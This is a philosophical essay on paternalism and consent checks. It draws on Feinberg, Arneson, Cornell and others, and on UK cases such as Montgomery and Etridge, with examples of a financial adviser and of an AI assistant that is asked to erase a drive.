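Suppose doctors could score understanding from 0 to 100 and required at least 60 for any decision about surgery. A patient scores 65 in a short interview that might be wrong by ten points either way. That is good enough for a minor procedure. If she is refusing an operation that would save her life, the doctors may want to be surer that her true score is at least 60, so they interview her again after she has slept. If the second, more reliable interview also gives 65, they must accept her refusal. Under a risk-relative standard, they might instead require 80 for the dangerous choice, and she would fail however carefully they measured her understanding.

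Feinberg distinguishes the standard of voluntariness from the standard of evidence (p. 126). When people have reason to presume that a choice is not voluntary and the harm would be grave, he says, the choice need not be more voluntary than in other cases, but the evidence that it is voluntary should perhaps meet a stricter standard. He suggests the law of wills as a partial model.

Feinberg's argument from the harm mistakes can cause is a much better reason to require stronger evidence than to set a higher standard. The *p* in the formula is the adviser's confidence, which the adviser can raise by asking better questions without demanding more of the client. But Feinberg's rules of thumb also change the standard itself. In his example, it is clear how drunk the man is, yet the man's choice passes at the icy pond and fails at the deep stream.

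One explanation for stricter tests is that riskier choices can require more understanding. A drunk man who wants to enter a stream has to understand that he could drown, and he may be unable to even if he understands that the water will be cold. This is a good reason to ask more of him, and it doesn't depend on disapproving of his choice. Where this reason doesn't apply, the soft paternalist seems to be saying that a half-voluntary choice deserves some respect, but not enough to outweigh a death. That may be right, but it weighs the person's autonomy against his welfare, as hard paternalists do with fully voluntary choices.

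Relying on evidence doesn't remove the danger of bias either. Some bioethicists presume that patients have capacity, then count a choice that few reasonable people would make as evidence that they lack it. A refusal likely to be fatal would therefore require more evidence of capacity than an acceptance, even though the standard for capacity stays the same. This explains why the two are treated differently, but it still counts the choice against the patient. A statutory rule that an unwise decision does not prove incapacity would give patients little protection if assessors could treat the unwisdom as strong evidence of incapacity and look no further.

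The adviser with the two hazy clients can use the distinction. He may question the woman with the savings more closely and explain what happens to shareholders in a bankruptcy. Once he is confident that she knows she could lose all the money, he should place the order, even if she can't discuss market volatility like a fund manager.

### Arneson's attack from two sides

Richard Arneson argues in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that soft paternalists face objections from two sides. Hard antipaternalists, who would leave a competent and uncoerced adult alone even when she is ill-informed, think soft paternalists interfere too much, while hard paternalists think they interfere too little. Arneson doubts that the idea of a voluntary choice can answer both objections.

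Arneson uses one of Feinberg's own comparisons against him. Feinberg likened a person's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. But a sovereign nation is free to mismanage its affairs and base its economic policy on "dreams and delusions". Nobody thinks the United States could send troops into Mexico to stop the Mexican government from acting on a false economic theory and still respect Mexico's right to govern itself. Arneson asks why sovereignty should protect ill-informed decisions by nations but not by people.

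Arneson adds that careless choices can express a person's character. A man who races his car on a foggy road may be the sort of person who does such things and is proud of it. If others try to stop him, he will say that it is his own life, and Arneson takes this as a genuine claim to self-determination. Feinberg had described nonvoluntary choices as the choices of "no one at all", which is an exaggeration in this man's case.

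The comparison with nations is less damaging than it looks, because an invasion is a drastic way to correct an error. If Mexico's president were about to sign a treaty after an aide had handed him the wrong document, a foreign diplomat could surely put a hand over the page. Feinberg needs only this sort of interference for most of his cases. But the comparison does show that a decision can be a person's own even when she has her facts wrong, and a soft paternalist has to explain why others may interfere in that case.

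Arneson also argues that voluntariness cannot matter as much as soft paternalism needs it to. A lucky person can have a wonderful life without ever making a choice that scores high on Feinberg's scale of voluntariness, while an unlucky person can make many fully voluntary choices that each lead to disaster. Arneson says Feinberg's theory makes a fetish of voluntary choice, because it lets a tiny difference in voluntariness around the threshold decide whether others may save someone from ruin.

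Arneson's test case is Tom, the Pouting Young Adult, who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, such as somebody else adopting the shelter rabbit he wanted. Tom is competent and knows that he would get over it, but he doesn't care. Arneson says that Feinberg must grant Tom a right to go ahead, and he takes this as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. Arneson stipulates that Tom has no hidden depression, but a real counsellor would suspect it, and Feinberg would let her stop Tom while she found out.

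Arneson also objects to antipaternalism because of who benefits from it, calling it an ideology of the good choosers. People differ in how well they make decisions, largely through luck in their genes and upbringing. Paternalism does little for good choosers but could greatly help bad choosers, who tend to be worse off already. A version of this objection applies to a check that asks a client to explain a risk in her own words. An articulate client with a terrible plan will pass the check without learning anything that might have protected her.

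Arneson tries to justify stopping Tom by proposing that each person has a duty to make something worthwhile of her life, for herself or for others. Edmundson (2005), in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, agrees that this fits most people's intuitions about the imaginary cases. But he points out that it needs an "ideal-regarding" account of a person's interests, which measures what is good for her against an ideal that she may not share. Edmundson thinks it may be worth accepting such an account, though Feinberg thought that needing one made a powerful case against paternalism. The duty would rarely help an adviser, because Arneson would allow coercion only when someone falls far short of it, and a woman who loses her savings on a bad investment has not done so.

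### Whether the line between hard and soft holds

Both of Arneson's attacks assume a reasonably clear line between soft and hard paternalism. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, thinks a careful definition can supply one. He warns that without it, people may approve a policy as soft paternalism when it is really hard paternalism. He considers soft paternalism itself difficult to put into practice but no longer of serious theoretical interest. The philosopher Jason Hanna disagrees. He examined several ways of drawing the distinction and concluded that it is surprisingly difficult to find one that fits people's intuitions, even though most opponents of paternalism rely on the distinction to explain why a bystander may stop the man on Mill's bridge.

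Defining which mistakes make interference soft is difficult. If interference is soft whenever the person lacks an important fact, a bystander may hold back a father who doesn't know that a bridge is unsafe, even if he would cross it anyway to reach his child. Feinberg borrows Aristotle's distinction between acting in ignorance and acting by reason of ignorance. The father acts in ignorance, but not by reason of it, because knowing the danger wouldn't change what he does. We could instead call interference soft only when the missing fact would change the person's mind. That protects the father, but it also allows interference with people who have heard the fact and refuse to believe it, including those who have every right to be stubborn. A third version could exclude mistakes that are the person's own fault, but then friends would have to let a diner poison himself if he laughed off a warning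 about his salt.

### The warning that the pedestrian does not believe

Feinberg and Arneson disagreed about this kind of mistake. Arneson's view in 1980 was close to hard antipaternalism, though by 2005 he thought he had defended it neither consistently nor successfully. Feinberg reports on page 130 that Arneson accepted that a bystander may stop a man who has no means of knowing that a bridge is unsafe. But if the man ignored a sign he could see warning of the danger, Arneson thought the mistake would be the man's own, and there would be no ground for even temporary interference.

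Feinberg replies with the example of a pedestrian who reads a sign warning that a bridge is unsafe and starts across anyway. A policeman calls out to him in case he cannot read English. The pedestrian answers that the warning is a lie, perhaps a capitalist plot, and that only the collapse of the bridge will convince him. Feinberg calls him wilful, perverse and slightly paranoid, but says he has still not chosen to fall on the rocks, so the policeman is permitted to stop him.

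This has the awkward result that if two men walk towards the same bridge after hearing the same warning, and only one believes it, the policeman is allowed to hold back only the one who doesn't. Feinberg accepts this because the man who believes the warning has chosen the danger. On Arneson's earlier view, the policeman's duty to both men ends once he has warned them.

Feinberg allows interference only when the danger is close to certain. An inventor who straps iron wings to his arms and climbs to the top of a tall building may not jump, however sincerely he expects to fly. But Feinberg also imagines a Dr Brink, who has spent ten years developing plastic wings and debating them with other scientists. Most of them think his data are poor and he is unlikely to succeed, but nobody knows for sure that he will fall. Feinberg would let him jump. He would also let a distinguished biochemist take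 a drug that a government laboratory considers harmful if the biochemist's own experiments suggest otherwise. The laboratory's view is only expert opinion, and while the question is still open, Dr Brink and the biochemist are entitled to make their own mistakes.

When someone disbelieves a warning, the certainty of the danger matters most. Suppose a user tells her AI assistant to erase an old drive. The assistant warns her that the drive holds the only copy of her accounts, and she clicks "I understand", but she thinks the warning is wrong because she remembers copying the accounts to an online folder. The assistant has checked the folder and found it empty. On Arneson's earlier view, the assistant should erase the drive because it has given a clear warning. Feinberg's view allows it to hold off, because she has not chosen to destroy her accounts and the assistant can be nearly certain that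 erasing the drive would destroy them. It would do better to show her the empty folder than to repeat the warning. If she says she doesn't care about the accounts, her mistake no longer matters and the assistant should go ahead.

The woman with the savings may click the same button while believing that her chosen company will never fail. If that is a forecast, she is closer to Dr Brink, because nobody knows that the company will collapse and she may back her own judgment against the experts'. But if she believes it because she thinks the government guarantees the value of her shares, as it does many bank deposits, the assistant can check and be sure that she is wrong. On Feinberg's view, it may then hold the order until she has seen the rules. On Arneson's earlier view, the assistant would let both orders through. A hard paternalist might stop either, and might also stop a client who believed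 every word of the warning, if the likely loss were bad enough.

An assistant can't detect these differences from a click, since a user who accepts a risk and one who thinks it imaginary press the same button. A hard antipaternalist wouldn't object, because on that view the warning was enough. An assistant that followed Feinberg would have to find out what the user believes. If she admits that she doesn't believe the warning, she may have to wait, even though she would have got what she asked for by keeping quiet.

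## The objection that asking is already disrespectful

Suppose the adviser asks the woman with the savings whether she is sure, she says yes, and he places the order before the price moves. He has not stopped her, lied to her or cost her any money. She may still leave angry, feeling that he treated her like a child. Feinberg's theory is little help with her complaint, because it is mainly about when others may interfere with a choice, and her choice went through.

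If the adviser wronged her, the wrong must lie in the low opinion that made him ask, in what she learned of that opinion from the question, or in the question's effect on her own thinking. Grill notes that some writers count an act as paternalistic only if the agent thinks himself superior to the other person in some way, a condition Grill leaves out of his own definition. Seana Shiffrin, Jonathan Quong, Nicolas Cornell and George Tsai all think something close to this condition explains why people resent paternalism.

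### A low opinion of the person's judgment

Shiffrin gave her account in 2000, in a paper defending a rule of contract law that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, quotes her definition. One person behaves paternalistically towards another if her behaviour:

- aims to affect the other person or something within that person's legitimate control;
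- substitutes her own judgment or agency for the other person's;
- concerns the other person's own interests, or matters that are legitimately under that person's control;
- rests on her belief that her judgment or agency is, or probably is, better in some respect.

Unlike Dworkin, Shiffrin thinks an act can be paternalistic even if it isn't aimed at the other person's good. In one of her examples, someone in an academic discussion takes over another person's question because she wants to hear it put properly. Shiffrin thinks the motive explains the insult, because it shows a failure to respect the other person's capacity to judge, her capacity to act, or her claim to be in charge of the matter. An adviser who thinks his client is brilliant could still fail to respect that claim if he behaved as though her money were partly his to manage.

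On Quong's account in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), a paternalist acts for someone's good because he doubts her ability to advance her own interests. Quong argues that treating an adult this way, even briefly, diminishes her moral status. A client can make this complaint even if she remains free to proceed, because it doesn't depend on her losing an option.

Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, objects that Quong's account demands the impossible if paternalism is always wrong to some degree and people have a duty to reduce wrongness. For example, an adviser who has watched a client lose money on three tips from her brother-in-law can keep quiet about the fourth, but he can't simply decide to trust her judgment of it.

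*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that a state does not diminish anyone's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgment. If the same is true of advisers, asking about the fourth tip is respectful enough, because the three bad ones justify the adviser's doubt. But the paper also argues that state paternalism has an advantage over paternalism between individuals because the state is distant from its citizens, so an adviser who deals with his client face to face may need a stronger justification.

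Quong rejected two better-known objections to paternalism, that people are the best judges of their own good and that paternalism violates their autonomy. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, defends both, and holds that the argument from autonomy allows only weak interventions within strict limits. A single question is about as weak as an intervention can be, so autonomy alone gives a critic little reason to object to it.

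### What the question tells her

Cornell agrees with Shiffrin that paternalism insults people, but he thinks the insult lies in the act's outward meaning. He defines an act as paternalistic if it provides some benefit and implicitly expresses that the agent knows better than the other person what will benefit that person. He thinks paternalism, when it is wrong, is wrong in the same way as an insult.

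People can insult others without meaning to. Cornell describes a park ranger who bans climbing on some rocks to protect the lichen, without thinking about the climbers. Because climbers have had accidents there, they may reasonably find the ban paternalistic, and learning that it was meant to protect the lichen does not necessarily remove the wrong.

The meaning of an act does depend on what justifications are available for it. In another of Cornell's examples, a man assumes Sally has no interest in him because she never rang back, until a friend mentions that she was having her wisdom teeth out. Even if she has no interest, her silence no longer expresses that. Similarly, if a company has two classes of share, an adviser has an obvious innocent reason to ask which one the client wants.

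For Cornell, an implied criticism can be insulting even when it is true. A stranger who correctly tells a man in the street that he dresses badly has still insulted him. Others argue that a justified judgment does not lower a person's status, so the two views disagree about whether the adviser who is right about the brother-in-law's tips has disrespected the client. Cornell's view seems closer to how people react, since they mind others repeatedly mentioning their weaknesses more than they mind others noticing them.

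But Cornell also thinks that people should be humble enough to accept some criticism, since everyone is often wrong about what is good for them. He cites unpublished work by Sunita Sah, Dena Gromet and Richard Larrick, which suggests that people object less to nudges when they have been reminded of their own weaknesses. Cornell would not mind his wife making him eat healthier food now and then, but he would have every right to object if she nagged him about many things. One implied criticism is compatible with respecting someone in general, but constant criticism suggests that she can't run her own life.

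Cornell thinks that a background of love and respect makes such interventions less offensive, as when one spouse steps in to protect the other. An adviser who has looked after a family for thirty years might claim a similar licence. Bengtson and Midtgaard deny that intimacy makes paternalism any less wrong, and they reject several explanations of why it would, including the expressive one. If they are right, that adviser needs as good a reason to question the family's judgment as she would need with a new client.

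### When giving reasons is the intrusion

Mill thought people may reason with, persuade and even entreat one another. Cholbi (2016) observes that some of Mill's remarks imply that paternalism consists of influencing people by means that are less than fully rational. On that view, an adviser who offers only reasons cannot be a paternalist.

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons may be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of her ability to recognize or weigh them, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is hers to deal with. Giving reasons too early can also crowd out her own thinking. Suppose a client has set aside Sunday to compare a company's accounts with its rivals', and her adviser rings on Saturday with six reasons not to buy. All six may be sound, but she has lost the chance to find them herself and to form a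 view before hearing his. He could have waited until Monday, unless her order was due to go through on Sunday night.

Tsai's critics disagree about what makes such persuasion wrong. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that it can be disrespectful but says the wrong is acting against the person's will, which suggests that the adviser could ask whether she wants his opinion. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve what she believes or knows.

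In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) treats trying to persuade people on moral questions as an essential way of recognizing them as rational agents. The same seems true of financial advice. An adviser who says nothing because he thinks his client is too stubborn to listen has as low an opinion of her as one who lectures her, and she loses the benefit of his knowledge.

### Four ways of asking

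These arguments matter for consent checks because the adviser has a choice of words. He could say any of the following to the woman with the savings:

- "Does 'all my savings' include your pension?"
- "If the company fails, shareholders usually get nothing back."
- "Are you sure?", for the third time, after she has said she knows she could lose everything.
- "Tell me why you want these shares, and then I'll place the order."

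The question about the pension is hard to fault on any of the accounts, as long as the adviser really doesn't know the answer. He is deferring to the client's knowledge of what she meant, and not knowing her aims doesn't imply contempt for her.

The sentence about shareholders isn't paternalistic on Quong's account, which requires the adviser to doubt his client's ability to pursue her own interests. He only has to think she is missing a fact, and a surgeon may reason perfectly well about her money without knowing who gets paid first in a bankruptcy. The adviser also doesn't substitute his judgment for the client's in Shiffrin's sense, because she still decides.

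Cornell would consider the setting. He denies that giving information always treats people as competent, and suggests that doubters try politely telling everyone in the queue at McDonald's about the nutritional content of their meals. Those customers did not ask, and most already know that the food is fattening. The client, however, has hired the adviser partly for his knowledge. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*, a blog post about a book critical of paternalism, includes among the features that separate harmless interventions from troubling ones whether the person invited them and could go elsewhere. Both favour the adviser, since the client sought his advice and can leave. He can also begin with "You may know this already", which is true and gives the client little to resent.

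Asking "Are you sure?" a third time is much harder to defend. Her earlier answers supplied all the information the question could get, so asking again only expresses doubt about her judgment. The adviser is also deciding for her that she hasn't finished deciding, which looks like the substitution in Shiffrin's definition. Cornell would call it nagging. Tsai's argument applies less directly, since the adviser is giving her no reasons. He could fairly raise the matter again if something had changed, such as the company issuing a profit warning that morning, but then he should tell her about the warning.

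Shiffrin's and Quong's accounts differ on when an adviser's demand for reasons is objectionable. An adviser often has a good use for a client's reasons. If she wants shares so that she can vote at the annual meeting, for example, one share may be enough. But if he makes his help depend on her answer, he claims the authority to approve her reasons. She may have told him all he needs to know about her understanding and still regard her motives as private. Quong could object only if doubt about her abilities prompted the demand, while Shiffrin could object even without such doubt if the adviser thought he was better placed to run this part of her life.

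The adviser may still ask questions the client would rather not be asked. Cornell treats paternalism as a reason against an act, but one that other reasons can outweigh, and avoiding the accidental loss of a pension matters more than a moment's irritation. That irritation is a good reason to say the sentence about shareholders only once, but a poor reason to leave it out.

### The person who does not want to know

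Some people would rather not hear even one sentence. A patient may not want to know her prognosis, and a client may say, "Don't go through the risks. I know there are some, and I'll only lose my nerve." The client is waiving her claim to the information. Ignorance usually makes a choice less voluntary, but she has chosen not to know. Similarly, someone who bids for a sealed box at an auction buys it voluntarily without knowing what is in it.

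Some medical ethicists have argued that patients may not refuse information, because without it they cannot make autonomous decisions about their treatment. Emma Bullock replies in *Mandatory Disclosure and Medical Paternalism* (2016) that disclosure can itself undermine a patient's ability to exercise her autonomy, or harm her health. A frightened patient may think less clearly after hearing a list of complications. Bullock concludes that doctors should decide case by case and should sometimes withhold information. She does not give patients an unconditional right to refuse information.

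Bullock's argument defeats a blanket duty to disclose, but it leaves the doctor weighing what is good for the patient, which is what Quong and Shiffrin object to. The philosopher Ben Davies gives patients more control. He thinks a patient may have an obligation to find something out and still have a right not to be told it by her doctors. A father of young children perhaps ought to learn whether he is dying, but that doesn't mean his doctor may tell him after he has asked her not to.

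A waiver is also a choice, and it can rest on a mistake. The client who says "I know there are some risks" may be imagining a bad year when she could lose everything. To find out whether she is, the adviser would apparently have to tell her what she does not want to hear. He could ask whether she understands what she is waiving, but she might brush that question aside too, and a very anxious adviser could have the same doubt about her response to each further check.

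The regress can stop early, because a person can waive information without knowing what it says. She needs to know roughly what kind of information it is, how much could depend on it, and that she can ask for it later. The adviser might say, "Some of this is about how much you could lose, and it changes some people's minds. Do you still want to skip it?" If she says yes, he has no reason to ask again unless he has evidence that she is confused or under pressure. A further question is worth asking only if a likely answer would change what he does, which is rarely true of questions about earlier questions. Under Feinberg's sliding threshold, he might accept a casual waiver for a fifty-pound purchase but want a clear one when her life savings are at stake.

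Offering information can give it away. If a doctor asks "Do you want to know the result?" only when a test for an incurable disease is positive, her patients will soon work out what the question means. Bullock points out that a policy of telling patients only good news defeats itself in much the same way. The doctor can avoid the problem by asking before the test, or by asking everyone the same question.

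A waiver covers only risks to the person who gives it. A patient whose infection could kill her husband can decline to hear her own prognosis, but she can't decline a warning on his behalf.

### Agreeing in advance to be checked

A client could settle most of this at the first meeting. She might tell the adviser which risks she wants to hear about, when he should ask before acting, and how long he should make her wait. A user might similarly tell an AI assistant always to ask before deleting anything. Such checks fall outside Dworkin's definition because the person has consented to them. Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2017) defends the view that paternalists fail to respect another person's rational will, which explains why this consent matters. An adviser or assistant that carries out a person's instructions is following that person's will, even when the instruction is to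 slow them down.

Grill holds consent to the same standard of voluntariness as any other action. A person can consent tacitly, but someone who only would have agreed if asked has not consented in the strict sense. An adviser therefore can't rely on a contract clause the client never noticed, or on the assumption that any sensible client would want to be asked.

Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who know that anyone can become depressed might all agree to a rule allowing brief interventions to prevent suicide. This hypothetical agreement may be a good argument for the rule, but it doesn't show that a particular person accepted it. Cornell is wary of implied consent for a similar reason, and argues instead that people cannot reasonably complain about interference that is mild enough. An adviser who asks one unrequested question would do better to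 rely on Cornell's argument than to claim that his client had agreed.

Real consent can be broad, as when someone hires a professional to run her finances, but Grill notes that she can normally withdraw it at any time. Volunteers in medical research can do the same. One exception is a person who appoints a guardian in case she becomes incapacitated, because she may later be unable to revoke the appointment.

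The hard case is a client who asked her adviser to wait a week before placing any large order and now wants him to ignore that rule. She may say that she made it when she knew nothing about shares and has since spent a year studying them. Her later decision is then better informed, and he should let her drop the rule. But suppose she rings at midnight, shouting that the price has doubled and that the rule was never meant for a chance like this. She is then much more like Odysseus begging his crew to untie him, and the adviser has more reason to keep to the delay.

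The adviser's promise alone can't settle the midnight case, because he made it to her and she can ordinarily release him from it. The agreement matters more as evidence. When she was calm, she predicted that she would one day feel like this and not be thinking straight, which is a good reason to doubt that her release is voluntary enough. A soft paternalist can therefore hold her to the delay, but for no longer than she originally asked. A hard antipaternalist would place the order because a competent adult is objecting now.

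She could have avoided some of this trouble by applying the week's delay to changes in the rule as well. She would always have been able to drop the rule, but only after waiting a week.

### Checks that protect the adviser or someone else

Many checks are not for the person's own good. On Shiffrin's and Quong's accounts, a bank that asks about risk only because it fears a lawsuit is not being paternalistic. Cornell accepts that this view is natural. A host who leaves out dessert because he thinks his guests are overweight seems paternalistic, while one who leaves it out to save money does not.

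But a selfish motive does not always remove the insult. Cornell considers a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets to reduce public spending on health. He still calls it paternalistic, because it still suggests that riders choose badly. The financial argument adds only that the rest of us care about their choices because we have to pay for them. "Sign here so that you can't blame us when you lose it all" is insulting in a similar way. "We have to ask everyone this" is kinder, provided it is true.

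An adviser who checks a client's consent to protect himself also uses her time for his own benefit. He may fairly require the check as a condition of doing business, but he should not present it as concern for her.

Checks for the sake of other people need a different defence. If half the savings belong to the client's husband, asking whether he has agreed is no more paternalistic than asking a seller whether she owns the car. Often the reasons are mixed. Grill's example is laws against drunk driving, which protect both the driver and everybody else on the road. An adviser with mixed reasons can test his checks by asking how much checking he could justify without counting the client's own good. The husband's share justifies finding out whether he agrees to the sale, but not making the client explain bankruptcy law.

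### Asking everyone the same question

An adviser who worries about giving offence can put the same question to every client. Cornell thinks that general rules, such as seat-belt laws, can be read as acknowledging failings that everybody shares. A policy that singles out one group is more likely to insult, especially if the group is already disadvantaged. He suggests that sending poor parents information about choosing schools may be more objectionable than spending more on each child in their neighbourhoods, because it implies that the parents don't know how to choose. *Paternalism at a Distance* also argues that general laws are less likely to stigmatise, although they can still give citizens reason to suspect lawmakers of contempt.

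Treating everyone alike means that many more people have to answer. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 orders from different clients, ten of whom have misunderstood what they are buying. If it questions them all, it interrupts 990 people who made no mistake. Suppose also that 200 of the clients are over seventy, and that six of the ten mistakes are theirs. If the firm questions only the over-seventies, it cuts the needless interruptions to 194, but it misses four mistakes and tells those 194 people that it doubts them because of their age. On Cornell's view, accurate statistics don't excuse this.

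The firm could instead decide whom to ask based on the order, and ask whenever someone moves more than half of her savings. If 50 orders qualify and eight of the ten mistakes are among them, it interrupts only 42 people needlessly. It can also give everyone it asks a reason unrelated to who she is. This works less well when one group places most of the orders that trigger the question. A bank that queried every transfer to a money-remittance company would mostly question migrants, even if its rule didn't mention them. Cornell describes something similar in the American welfare reforms of 1996, which required recipients to work. The rules were worded neutrally, but many people took them as a judgment on black Americans and unmarried mothers.

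## What law and professional rules require advisers to ask

Courts, legislators and professional bodies tell doctors, lawyers and bankers what they must ask clients or explain to them, and usually when to ask and who decides afterwards. The rules differ a good deal, partly because some rule-makers wanted to stop advisers from following instructions blindly, while others wanted to stop them from taking over the client's decision.

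### Two ways to fail a client

The American philosopher and lawyer Richard Wasserstrom accused his profession of both failures in "Lawyers as Professionals" (1975). He called the lawyer an "amoral technician" (quoted in the lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25*), whose skills are available to any client with a lawful aim. Such a lawyer would draft a will for a woman who is disinheriting her children because they protest against a war. Wasserstrom accepted this attitude in criminal defence, where the accused may lose his liberty and the prosecution has the vast resources of the state, but he doubted that the same reasons justified it in other legal work.

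*The Role of Attorney Conscience* defends the lawyer's role as a technician on democratic grounds. Voters can remove members of Congress but not a lawyer, so a lawyer who refuses to help with a tax loophole replaces Congress's judgment with her own.

That dispute is mostly about harm to other people, but a technician can also fail the client herself by faithfully carrying out her mistake.

Wasserstrom also charged that lawyers dominate their clients. He argued that they assume they know a client's interests best, even outside their expertise, and that their jargon keeps the client from judging her own case. In *Paternalism and the Legal Profession* (1981), the legal philosopher David Luban tried to say when such paternalism is wrong. He distinguished a client's passing wants from her values, which are the commitments she most identifies with, and from her interests, such as money and freedom.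 He argued that a lawyer may sometimes put a client's interests ahead of her wants, but not ahead of her values.

Luban (2005), in *Lawyers as Upholders of Human Dignity (When They Aren't Busy Assaulting It)*, tested this view on the case of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who posted bombs to people he associated with modern technology. His lawyers thought only a mental illness defence might save him from execution. Kaczynski hated this idea because it would lead millions of people to dismiss his manifesto against technological society as the work of a lunatic. The lawyers persuaded him to see a psychiatrist by assuring him they would use the evidence only at sentencing, if he was convicted, but then announced they would use it at trial. The judge refused to let him represent himself, and he pleaded guilty in return for a life sentence.

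Luban calls Kaczynski an evil man but thinks his lawyers wronged him by making what he cared about most look like nonsense. In Luban's view, the wrong had little to do with autonomy, since it hardly matters who chooses how a man will be convicted.

Kaczynski's case doesn't separate commitments from autonomy as clearly as Luban suggests, because the lawyers also misled him about how they would use his interviews. That would count against them on Feinberg's theory even if Kaczynski had cared about nothing in particular. Luban's view also gives less protection to a whim. Feinberg would let a competent woman bet fifty pounds on a horse because she likes its name, while Luban's lawyer could weigh that wish against her bank balance. But Luban does give advisers a reason to ask why a client refuses the sensible course, since her answer may show that she would lose something the adviser hadn't considered.

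### What a doctor must tell a patient

British law on medical advice changed with *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had insulin-dependent diabetes, and women with this condition tend to have large babies. She faced a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her about the risk, because she believed that most diabetic women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean section and that this would be against their interests. The baby's shoulders did stick, and he was severely injured by lack of oxygen.

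Two Scottish courts ruled against Mrs Montgomery under the *Bolam* test, which says a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the doctor's actions. The UK Supreme Court ruled in her favour on appeal. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed thought the test suited questions of medical skill, such as how likely a complication is, but not whether to tell the patient about it. They reasoned that doctors differ over disclosure largely because they differ over how much respect they owe their patients.

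A doctor must now take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risks of the treatment she recommends, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would. The second half of the test comes from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye. An operation risked blinding the other, and that risk mattered far more to her than it would have to most patients.

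The court refused to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material. A patient may care about a one-in-a-hundred chance if the harm would change her life, or if she could easily avoid it by choosing another treatment. As with Feinberg's threshold, gravity and probability both count, but here they determine how much the doctor has to tell the patient rather than how well the patient has to reason.

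The justices described the doctor's task as a dialogue with the patient, and said that "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form" does not complete it. They answered the complaint that doctors have no time for such conversations by saying that a legal duty makes even a hurried doctor, or one who communicates badly, pause and have the discussion.

A patient may decline to hear about the risks. A doctor may also withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health and, in an emergency, may treat an unconscious patient without discussion. The justices warned doctors not to use the health exception to prevent a choice they think unwise. Dr McLellan's policy did this, which helped to decide the case in Mrs Montgomery's favour. To win, Mrs Montgomery had to show that she would have chosen a caesarean if warned, and the best evidence was Dr McLellan's own statement that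 she no doubt would have.

Once the patient knows the risks, she decides. Lady Hale added that a woman may consider her own values, including how much natural childbirth matters to her, and that doctors must respect her choice unless she lacks legal capacity. But the patient has much more control over refusing treatment than over getting it, because she cannot make a doctor offer treatment that the doctor considers futile or inappropriate.

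Doctors also keep some control over which options they present. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors decide which alternative treatments are reasonable, using their professional judgment. A doctor need not mention a treatment if a responsible body of doctors would support leaving it out, even if the patient would have liked to consider it.

### Unwise decisions and mental capacity

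In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that a person has the capacity to make a decision until someone establishes that she lacks it. They must try all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to, and they may not treat her as unable "merely because" her decision is unwise.

Section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* contains the test. A person cannot make a decision for herself if she is unable to do any one of the following:

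- understand the information relevant to the decision;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it in deciding;
- communicate the decision.

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. This makes the legal test much narrower than Feinberg's list of defects. A healthy client who wrongly believes that the government guarantees her shares does not lack capacity, and neither does a healthy woman whose brother is threatening her. English courts use separate powers to protect adults who are being threatened.

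The statute has no express sliding scale like the one bioethicists dispute. Most of the assessor's room for judgment comes from the requirement that a patient be able to weigh information. Suppose a patient can repeat that she will probably die without an operation, but gives this little importance. She may be failing to weigh the information, or she may have weighed it and reached an unusual answer. An assessor who can't tell which may go back to judging the decision itself. The word "merely" also allows the assessor to count an unwise decision as evidence of incapacity.

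If the person lacks capacity, whoever acts for her must act in her best interests and must first consider whether something less restrictive would serve the purpose. A doctor or adviser who thinks her decision is foolish must establish that she lacks capacity before deciding for her.

### The wife who guarantees her husband's debts

English courts require a more thorough conversation when a wife offers the family home as security for her husband's business debts. The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals. The wives typically said their husbands had pressured or misled them into signing. Lord Nicholls thought it neither desirable nor practicable for banks to investigate a marriage. Instead, the bank must take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that someone has made clear to the wife how the transaction could affect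 her. It normally does this by getting written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her.

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and use language she can follow. Lord Nicholls set out the least that the meeting should cover:

1. Explain the documents and their practical consequences, including that she could lose her home and become bankrupt.
2. Discuss how serious the risk is. This includes the purpose, size and terms of the loan, whether the bank could lend more without asking her, and whether the couple has other means of repaying it.
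3. Tell her that she has a choice, and that the decision is hers alone.
4. Check whether she wants to go ahead, and whether the solicitor should confirm this to the bank or first try to negotiate better terms.

The bank must give the solicitor the financial information they need. If it suspects that the husband has misled his wife or that she is not acting freely, it must tell the solicitor why.

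If the solicitor thinks the transaction is a bad bargain, he can strongly advise the wife against signing, but he may not veto it by withholding his confirmation. Lord Nicholls said that a wife may enter a financially unwise transaction for her own reasons, such as saving the business that supports the family or standing by her husband. The solicitor should decline to act further only in an exceptional case, where it is glaringly obvious that she is being "grievously wronged".

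This is close to what Feinberg would want. The court asked for a conversation that might reveal whether the wife had made a mistake or chosen freely, and it presumed neither. The private meeting is particularly useful because a wife may say things she wouldn't say in front of her husband, though fear of him may still keep her quiet.

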